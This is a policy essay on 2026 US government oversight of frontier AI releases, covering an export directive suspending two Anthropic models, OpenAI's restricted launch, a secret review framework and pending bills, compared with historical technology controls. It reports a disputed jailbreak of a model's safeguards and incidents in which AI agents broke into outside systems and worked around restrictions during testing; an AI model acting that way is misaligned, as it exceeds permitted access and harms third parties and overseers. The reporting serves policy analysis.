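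*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of policy to this announcement. Until then, Bullock writes, officials had dismissed worries about AI and national security and had mostly tried to pre-empt state safety laws. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, gave a similar account on a podcast. He complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "got everyone really worried", but conceded that there was "some truth to it". Officials in this case acted on a company's warning about its own product, whereas Congress had tightened the drug laws after people died.

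### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on testing AI models, but the White House postponed the ceremony because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

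The order, which the government published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary system with these parts:

- The government tests how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, using a classified method. The director of the NSA decides which of them count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on would count.
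- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Biden's order was compulsory and used a compute threshold to determine which models it covered. Trump's order is voluntary and relies on tests of a model's capabilities, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so being unusually good at helping people make biological weapons would not bring a model under the order.

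The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers stay out, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Storing details of the most advanced models on government computers could also attract spies and criminals. But the government also had its own reasons to want early access. On 5 June Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to get the most advanced models to agency staff.

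The same order includes a control on the use of AI, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use it to break into computers.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read as authorising a compulsory licensing or approval system. Officials therefore can't rely on that section to demand a licence, but it doesn't stop them from using another law to do so, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

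### Anthropic takes two models offline

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only a limited group of customers could use it.

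At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

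The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said that the jailbreak could turn the model into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

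Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also objected to recalling a model over such a jailbreak, arguing that every company's safeguards have them and that applying this standard would stop nearly all new releases.

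The outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. The government gave no details in its letter, and Anthropic had received only a spoken account of the evidence.

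Some critics suspected that the restriction on Anthropic was politically motivated. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right. But two weeks later the White House also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute, so hostility towards Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. It might still explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request, as OpenAI did.

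On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials may have restored Mythos 5 first, despite its fewer safeguards, because they were mainly worried about who had access and could check a short list of companies but not the general public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

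### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence, without first writing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly often for chip sales to China, but never for anything as broad as all foreign use of an AI model.

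Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds weaknesses in it. The regulation the letter cited covers military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national, which would include a French student at an American university. The letter also didn't explain what military intelligence had to do with the models.

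The second weakness would matter for any future attempt. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers over the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count as receiving it.

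Officials had the same difficulty with Chinese companies that rented chips in foreign data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to the remote use of chips. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

One of the government's two possible replies is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay answers that the rules already deal with a similar case. Sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

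The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build hacking tools. This is more convincing, but it would justify controlling those answers rather than the whole model. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards didn't reliably block such answers.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials, which a related sanctions law exempts from control. The encryption cases of the 1990s raised a similar question about source code. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit, which left unsettled whether access to a model is an export.

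The Commerce Department wanted to take a product off the market but had no law for doing so, so it used a law written for a different purpose. The FDA was in a similar position in 1937, when it could recover a deadly medicine only because the label was false. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

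### OpenAI's twenty customers

On 25 June 2026, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and announced the next day that about 20 customers, which it didn't name, would get the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross OpenAI's own threshold for risk. But it conceded that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen dangers. It also said it hoped this kind of government process would not become permanent.

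The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, then tested the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had given it the "green light".

A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is legally correct, since Congress has never required approval for an AI model. But OpenAI had said that a staggered release was not its preference, and it agreed to one two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to take two models offline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement a system of "soft compliance". She says that once the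 White House decides a model is a security risk, the developer has no real room to refuse.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that officials were choosing company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 set a deadline for the government's decision and described the evidence companies had to provide. OpenAI had neither in June, because the framework that Trump's order called for did not exist yet.

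### A framework that the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the contents or say when companies would start using the framework. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

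What outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it doesn't clearly define either of these.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and need not submit early versions. Officials from several agencies will run the review, according to Fortune (2026).

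The second of these rules excludes some of the models that worry Washington most. Fortune points out that open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot keep coming close to the best American ones. But an American review could hardly stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Exempting American developers of open models from review might also help them catch up with the leaders.

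Keeping the AI review framework secret may give the big companies an advantage, because they have seen the rules and most of their smaller competitors haven't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that organisations from both the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview of it left out most open-source developers.

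The government has a reasonable case for keeping its tests secret, because a developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA uses could train its model to do badly on them. But this doesn't explain why the government can't say which kinds of model are covered, who decides, how long a decision takes or how a company can challenge it.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for disclosure of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the system has no legal basis. This argument is stronger if companies really have no choice about taking part, because a government doesn't normally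 need a law to test a product that somebody has volunteered. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

### Accidents before release

While officials were finishing the framework, AI models began causing problems at an earlier stage, during testing. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems. By 10 September, CBS News had reported another incident at Anthropic, calling it the fourth of its kind.

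In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that the company's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

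The companies disclosed these incidents after the June order, so the incidents can't explain it. But they show a limit of the August framework. They happened while developers were testing the models or using them internally, and some of this work may happen months before a launch. If the government first sees a model when it is nearly ready for sale, its review will come too late to prevent such accidents. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses also risk accidents during research.

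The administration went further in the autumn, with an accord on frontier AI in September and a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. The name reflects an order the president signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced the order in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the "era of super intelligence".

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors could look at how a company tests and uses its models internally, which the framework's review of nearly finished models doesn't cover. The deadline is well before 2028, when Illinois will start requiring yearly audits. But Congress has passed no law requiring these audits, so the Force, like the framework, depends heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation.

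### What the bills in Congress would control

By early December members of Congress had written at least five proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. They differ most in how early they would intervene:

| Proposal | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Large developers publish a safety framework, and government testing is voluntary | No limits |
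| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations evaluate models, and the government can block dangerous ones | No limits |
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval for each advanced model | No limits |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models before anyone uses them, even inside the company | The government can require limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs |
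| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent systems | A pause on advanced development, and permits |

The first two share an origin. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would require companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, much as the state laws do. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which added independent audits and incident reports and varied duties by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes this version.

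Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER is the least demanding because it would set no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, as American law has required for medicines since 1962. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. It would also answer Trahan's complaint, since a company could at least cite a statute if officials treated it unfairly.

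Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, wrote the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff begin using them, the stage at which some of this year's incidents happened. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed other people through unintended actions. This liability is a downstream control, and it raises Shavell's old question of whether the company could pay for the worst accident.

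The draft also goes beyond release by letting CAISI require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. If a company had to keep the compute for its next model to three times what the last one took, an inspector could compare that limit with the number of chips in use. For a limit on capabilities, both sides would first have to agree on a test, and the company might find out only after training the model that it had broken the limit.

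CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further still. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalise some of today's models. A rule based on a list of traits has the same weakness as the 2026 policy on dangerous viruses, because researchers often can't tell in advance what an experiment will produce.

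Most of the government's actions and proposals in 2026 concern the release of models. The June directive withdrew models that were already on sale, the framework provides for review of models about to go on sale, and MONITOR would license models at that same stage. Only SAFE AI and the Ban Act would let the government limit what a company develops.

The bills' provisions on state laws have changed faster than any others. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would probably have suspended the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The July version of FRONTIER still aimed for uniform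 national standards.

None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The recombinant DNA bills stalled over this issue in 1978, and avoiding it may not remove the difficulty. OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace the state laws, while Anthropic opposes replacing them unless the federal law is at least as strong. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan is still talking to him. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

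The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as SAFE AI became law, but most other measures in the bill would start 18 months later. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control.

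## Which conditions preceded the historical shifts

Several bills before Congress would put AI under upstream control, which governments have already tried with the seven technologies described earlier. The table gives the answers to the seven opening questions for each technology. Chemical and biological weapons have separate rows because their two treaties had such different results. The waiting time is measured from the first recorded warning to the first binding upstream rule, including rules that bind only people with government grants.

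| Case | Triggering event | Had rules on use failed? | Could anyone undo the harm? | Chokepoint | Developers | Did insiders ask for control? | Government leverage | Years from warning to rule | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Hiroshima, then India's test | Yes, by 1974 | No | Uranium, then enrichment and reprocessing | A few governments | Yes | Owned the plants, supplied other countries | 11 (1935–1946) | Yes, in changed form |
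| Chemical weapons | Iraq's attacks | Yes | No | Partly: ingredients and equipment | Few arsenals, many factories | Industry did, in 1989 | Owned the arsenals, licensed exports | 59 (1925–1984) | Yes, with violations |
| Biological weapons | None | Not clearly | No | No | A few governments | Partly: advisers saw little use for them | Owned the arsenals | 50 (1925–1975) | In law, but the Soviet Union cheated for 20 years |
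| Medicines | Elixir Sulfanilamide, then thalidomide | Yes | No | No | Many companies | No | Control of sales | 5 (1933–1938) | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Ozone hole | Yes | Not for decades | CFC factories | A few companies | Scientists in 1974, DuPont in 1986 | Quotas and trade bans | 15 (1974–1989) | Yes, and became stricter |
| Recombinant DNA | None, only planned experiments | No such rules | Scientists feared not | No | A small field | Yes | Grants | 3 (1973–1976) | Loosened from 1978 |
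| Gain-of-function research | Bird flu papers, accidents, COVID-19 | No such rules | No | Weak | Dozens of projects | Divided | Grants | 2 (2011–2013) | Rewritten repeatedly |
| Cryptography | None | No such rules | Not once code was public | No | A few dozen researchers, later hundreds of products | No | Grants, patents, export licences | 0 (old rules applied) | Mostly abandoned by 2000 |

Some of the dates are judgement calls. The nuclear figure would fall to eight years if counted from the discovery of fission instead of Szilard's 1935 proposal. The United States also banned most CFC sprays only four years after the first warning about ozone.

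### What the lasting controls have in common

The four controls that have kept most of their force are those on nuclear materials, chemical weapons, medicines and ozone-depleting chemicals. In all four cases, the harm was hard to undo and the government had some leverage. These conditions don't explain why some controls lasted, because they were also present for the controls that weakened or collapsed. All four also followed a dramatic event, but so did the unstable rules on gain-of-function research.

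The failure of an earlier rule on use is the condition that best matches the lasting cases. Governments had banned gas warfare, policed drug labels, banned most CFC sprays and accepted India's promise to use its reactor peacefully. Each measure had visibly fallen short before governments turned to regulating development. The shift came between nine years (CFC sprays) and about sixty years (gas warfare) after the original measure.

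This pattern may arise because opponents of an upstream control usually argue that punishing misuse would be enough, which is harder to maintain once that approach has failed in public. An earlier rule may also leave behind an agency with staff and allies, such as the FDA in 1937. But a rule on use can only fail after people have used the technology for a while, and by then they know more about its dangers, so the lasting controls may simply have been better informed.

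American drug law has lasted since 1938 without a chokepoint, a small number of developers or a request from the industry, so none of these conditions is essential. Drug companies have to sell openly, whereas germ weapons programmes and people who give away encryption software don't need customers.

Conditions on research grants arrived fastest, within two or three years, because an agency can write them without waiting for a legislature. For the same reason, officials can easily rewrite them. The four lasting controls took 5 to 59 years to arrive and mostly rest on statutes or treaties.

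### How a control gets onto the agenda

The best-known theory of how issues get onto a government's agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams of activity in American government:

- problems competing for officials' attention
- policies, meaning the solutions that specialists have proposed
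- politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public will support

Occasionally a window opens in which someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who try to do this policy entrepreneurs. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, quote the theory's central prediction that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready to join and an entrepreneur pushes for the change.

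The ozone treaty came when an urgent problem, a workable proposal and political support were all present. By 1980 the EPA had worked out how to cap CFC production, but estimates of ozone loss were falling and the new administration wasn't interested. By 1987 the ozone hole had made the problem look urgent, DuPont had switched from opposing controls to supporting them, and governments adopted much the same idea. The Baruch Plan of 1946 addressed an urgent problem with a detailed proposal, but lacked political support. Hatz similarly reports, from research on early nuclear history, that a powerful new technology can briefly make radical proposals possible, though most still fail. In cryptography, Admiral Inman had a draft bill and was willing to push for it, but few in Congress thought there was a problem.

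The 1938 drug law fits Kingdon's theory less well. Under the theory, a proposal should be ready when the policy window opens, but nobody had put the new-drug rule into a bill until after the elixir deaths.

More seriously, the theory can be made to fit almost any law after the fact, since every law has a problem, a proposal and some politics behind it. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg acknowledge the complaint that scholars have used the theory to tell stories instead of testing hypotheses, though they think researchers now have the tools to do better. In these cases, the theory is most useful for explaining failures, because it helps identify what was missing.

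Kingdon thought that problems often need a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event, to draw attention to them. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists his criteria. The event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in one area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will attract.

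India's nuclear test and the elixir deaths come close to meeting these criteria, but other events behind the lasting controls don't. German doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects eight months before the *Washington Post* made the drug an American scandal. Iraq's gas attacks continued for years. The ozone hole appeared every spring over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. According to the publisher of *After Disaster*, Birkland developed his ideas by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. That may be why the ideas suit accidents better than scientific discoveries.

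DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and it wasn't confined to one place. It still dominated attention in Congress and the press. American rules on dangerous viruses became stricter, but only several years later.

Other findings that DeLeo and colleagues review fit the cases better. Single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change, which usually follows accumulated experience. Several drug disasters preceded the elixir, and the dispute over gain-of-function research had been running for eight years before the pandemic. An event can also break a deadlock over an existing bill, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did for the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and thalidomide did for Kefauver's drug bill. But school shootings get a great deal of attention and seldom lead to new laws, partly because rival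 groups compete to define the problem.

A warning from insiders can lead to regulation without a triggering event. Berg's group got rules on recombinant DNA within three years, without any accident, by asking the agency that funded much of the research. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg as later admitting that the group privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though nobody could say the risk was zero. Governments can't count on insiders to be this cautious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do about their products.

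### What makes a control workable

Regulators needed a practical way to enforce controls, which public alarm alone didn't provide. Inspectors could measure nuclear material at a limited number of plants, and the EPA could check the records of a few CFC producers. Recombinant DNA research had no physical chokepoint, but the NIH could withhold grants.

In his comparison for RAND, Vermeer asks whether each technology posed security or safety risks, had dual uses, was hard to develop and depended on physical assets that governments could control. Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption posed risks and had dual uses, but it was easy to develop and did not depend on such assets. Physical assets make control easier, but they do not give governments a reason to seek it. The internet depended on equipment that governments could control, but nobody saw an obvious danger to human safety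 when it began, and the US government deliberately left its technical standards to private organisations.

Vermeer says genetic engineering has controllable physical assets, such as cell cultures, whereas the table above lists no chokepoint for recombinant DNA. The difference is mostly in definitions. A government can regulate a laboratory's cultures, but it can't cut off the supply because any competent biologist can grow more.

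### What makes a control last

Controls are easier to defend when new evidence keeps confirming the danger. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, measured ozone loss worsened, and governments tightened the treaty. The NIH reasonably relaxed its guidelines on laboratory bacteria when new evidence suggested the danger was lower than feared. Scientists' estimates of the risk from gain-of-function research differ by more than a factor of a million, and each administration since 2014 has written its own policy.

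Substitutes also help, because they let people comply without giving up much. Hairspray manufacturers could use other propellants, and chemical companies could keep selling pesticides and plastics. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still buy reactors and fuel. But banks that needed strong encryption had no such substitute, because a 40-bit key was too weak.

A government needs other countries' cooperation most when foreign suppliers can provide what it withholds. The agreements on nuclear equipment and CFCs held, but the one on encryption didn't. Drug approval depends less on cooperation, since the FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies while German ones were selling it.

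### Why cryptography was different

Cryptography is the only case in the table that lacked all three conditions: a triggering event, a chokepoint and insiders who wanted control. Each condition was also missing from another case, since the Biological Weapons Convention had no triggering event or chokepoint and drug companies didn't ask for control.

It is also the only case in which the government mainly extended existing rules to a new civilian technology. The arms-export rules dated from a time when armies and diplomats were almost the only users of strong encryption. Officials therefore never had to convince Congress that civilian encryption was dangerous before controlling it, and they had little support when companies began to object.

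The encryption controls were also unusual because they restricted a product that protected people. Unlike cutting CFCs, which reduced skin cancer, weakening encryption made it easier to steal from ordinary customers.

Vermeer puts more weight on consensus. Around 1980 the NSA persuaded academics that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research. He thinks the controls failed because that agreement broke down, in part because companies felt excluded from decisions. Commercial demand could explain both the breakdown and the failure, since companies had less reason to agree with the NSA once its rules were costing them sales. Vermeer also says legislation and court rulings weakened the controls, but commercial demand fits the timing of the relaxations better.

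### Nanotechnology and synthetic DNA

Technologies that drew warnings like those in the table, but no similar controls, provide a check on the pattern.

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might spread out of control and destroy living things. Others worried about a more immediate risk, that very small particles in ordinary products might be toxic. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers six attempts by scientists or companies to regulate themselves, and counts the one in nanotechnology as a failure because the risks never seemed real enough.

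Governments have mostly regulated nanotechnology through rules on chemicals and products. Since 2020, for example, the EU's chemicals law has required companies to provide specific safety information on materials in nano form. As of 2026, there appears to be no general control on nanotechnology research comparable to the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. The field had no disaster, no obvious chokepoint and no leading group of scientists who stopped their own work, so it fits the pattern in the table.

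Commercial DNA synthesis, in which companies make DNA to order, had a chokepoint, few producers and support from insiders, but screening orders for sequences from dangerous germs stayed voluntary in the United States for about two decades. Some companies have screened orders since the 2000s. Loke reports that four companies controlled 80% of the market, and that large pharmaceutical customers pressed suppliers to screen. The US government then published its own guidance, which was weaker than the companies' standards.

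On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes it a condition of federal life sciences funding. NTI explains the main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.
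- The benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

The policy still does not cover private buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other gaps identified by biologists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks orders for short fragments could evade screening, and Gigi Gronvall notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories. Bipartisan bills are pending in both houses of Congress. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, perhaps because companies that screen now have to compete with those that don't. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

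Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the recent momentum for screening to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and several biosecurity incidents. The new policy also came out of the 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research. In Kingdon's terms, the dispute over dangerous viruses opened a policy window, and a proposal that had been waiting for years went through it. The long wait suggests that a chokepoint and a willing industry are not enough to produce a binding rule. The companies' own screening may have made a rule seem less urgent.

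AI Impacts describes another field in which warnings led to no binding rule. Since about 2005, some astronomers and others have objected to sending messages into space because hostile aliens might receive them. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to send such messages, but never adopted it. No event had made the danger seem real, and the committee had no power over people with transmitters.

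### Where the comparisons of self-restraint agree

Loke lists five things that seem to make self-policing more likely: a prominent risk, the threat of government regulation, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from respected scientists. Prominent risk and support from insiders correspond to conditions in the table. A small field seems to matter more for self-policing than for law, since the chemical and drug industries were large when governments regulated them. Loke also finds that governments usually turn voluntary rules into official ones later, as they did with fission secrecy and the Asilomar recommendations.

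Vermeer likewise thinks the recombinant DNA halt held because few researchers were involved and they kept to narrow technical questions. He contrasts it with the editing of human embryos, where changes pass to later generations. Scientists called for a halt in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped it. A Chinese court sentenced the researcher to three years in prison, and scientists then disagreed about whether a new moratorium would help. By that time the field was larger, more money was at stake, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety.

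### How little a few cases can prove

Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, but the table has only eight rows, so most combinations never appear in it. It is therefore impossible to change one condition while holding the others constant.

With so few rows, a pattern can also appear by luck. Suppose somebody filled in the seven columns by tossing a coin for each cell, then looked for a column that matched the four lasting controls and the four others. The chance of finding at least one match depends on how many mismatched cells are acceptable:

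| Mismatches allowed in a column | Chance for one column | Chance for at least one of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 256 (0.4%) | 3% |
| 1 | 9 in 256 (3.5%) | 22% |
| 2 | 37 in 256 (14.5%) | 66% |

The column on failed rules of use matches all eight rows, but this is weak evidence because two of the entries could reasonably be marked as non-matches. No rules on the use of nuclear energy had failed when Congress passed the 1946 Act, and it is debatable whether the Geneva Protocol had failed for germ weapons. The evidence is weaker still when whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended.

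The cases also influenced one another. Inman modelled his cryptography bill on the Atomic Energy Act, and the NIH reused its grant conditions for gain-of-function research. Most of the domestic laws in the table are American, so some of the patterns may have more to do with Congress than with technology. Loke similarly warns against drawing general conclusions from six cases, many of them in biotechnology.

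A few cases can rule out simple claims more easily than they can establish causes. Drug law shows that upstream control can last without a physical chokepoint, and the long delay in controlling synthetic DNA shows that having a chokepoint does not always lead quickly to control.

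## How far the same conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI has not had a disaster like thalidomide. The most alarming events of 2026 were the break-ins that AI agents carried out during testing and Anthropic's warning that its model Mythos could help hackers. These are closer to the laboratory accidents of 2014. Those accidents were enough to pause funding for some virus research, although the rules that followed have been unstable. The AI incidents are more direct evidence because they involved the technology in dispute.

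### Regulating models, uses or companies

The condition most closely associated with lasting controls on development was the visible failure of a rule on use. AI doesn't clearly meet this condition, partly because the main rules on its use have barely been tried. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027. Opponents of regulating development can therefore still argue that punishing misuse would be enough.

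Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the first full case for regulating development. They gave three reasons:

- A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expected nor noticed.
- Once many people are using a model, it is hard to stop some of them from misusing it.
- Models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards.

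"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce both, possibly including licences to release a model and perhaps to develop one. The duties would cover models that could prove dangerous, because developers would have to assess the risk before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. The paper conceded that its definition of such models was too imprecise to put into law. In its view, the models on the market in 2023 did not yet pose severe risks to public safety.

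Perault (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues the opposite in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how hammers are made. Governments also held people responsible for what they did online and did not regulate the internet's basic protocols. Laws on fraud and civil rights contain no exception for AI, so Perault would rather governments train prosecutors to enforce them than regulate AI development.

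Perault is right about most technologies, but medicines, CFCs and enriched uranium are exceptions. The hammer comparison fits a person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud, but it fits poorly when an agent breaks into a computer system without being told to, because there is no human attacker to punish.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, object for a different reason. They argue that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an action is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request to find the flaws in a program might come from the engineer who maintains it or from a thief, who can leave out the incriminating details. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led the government to restrict Fable 5 in June was a request of this kind.

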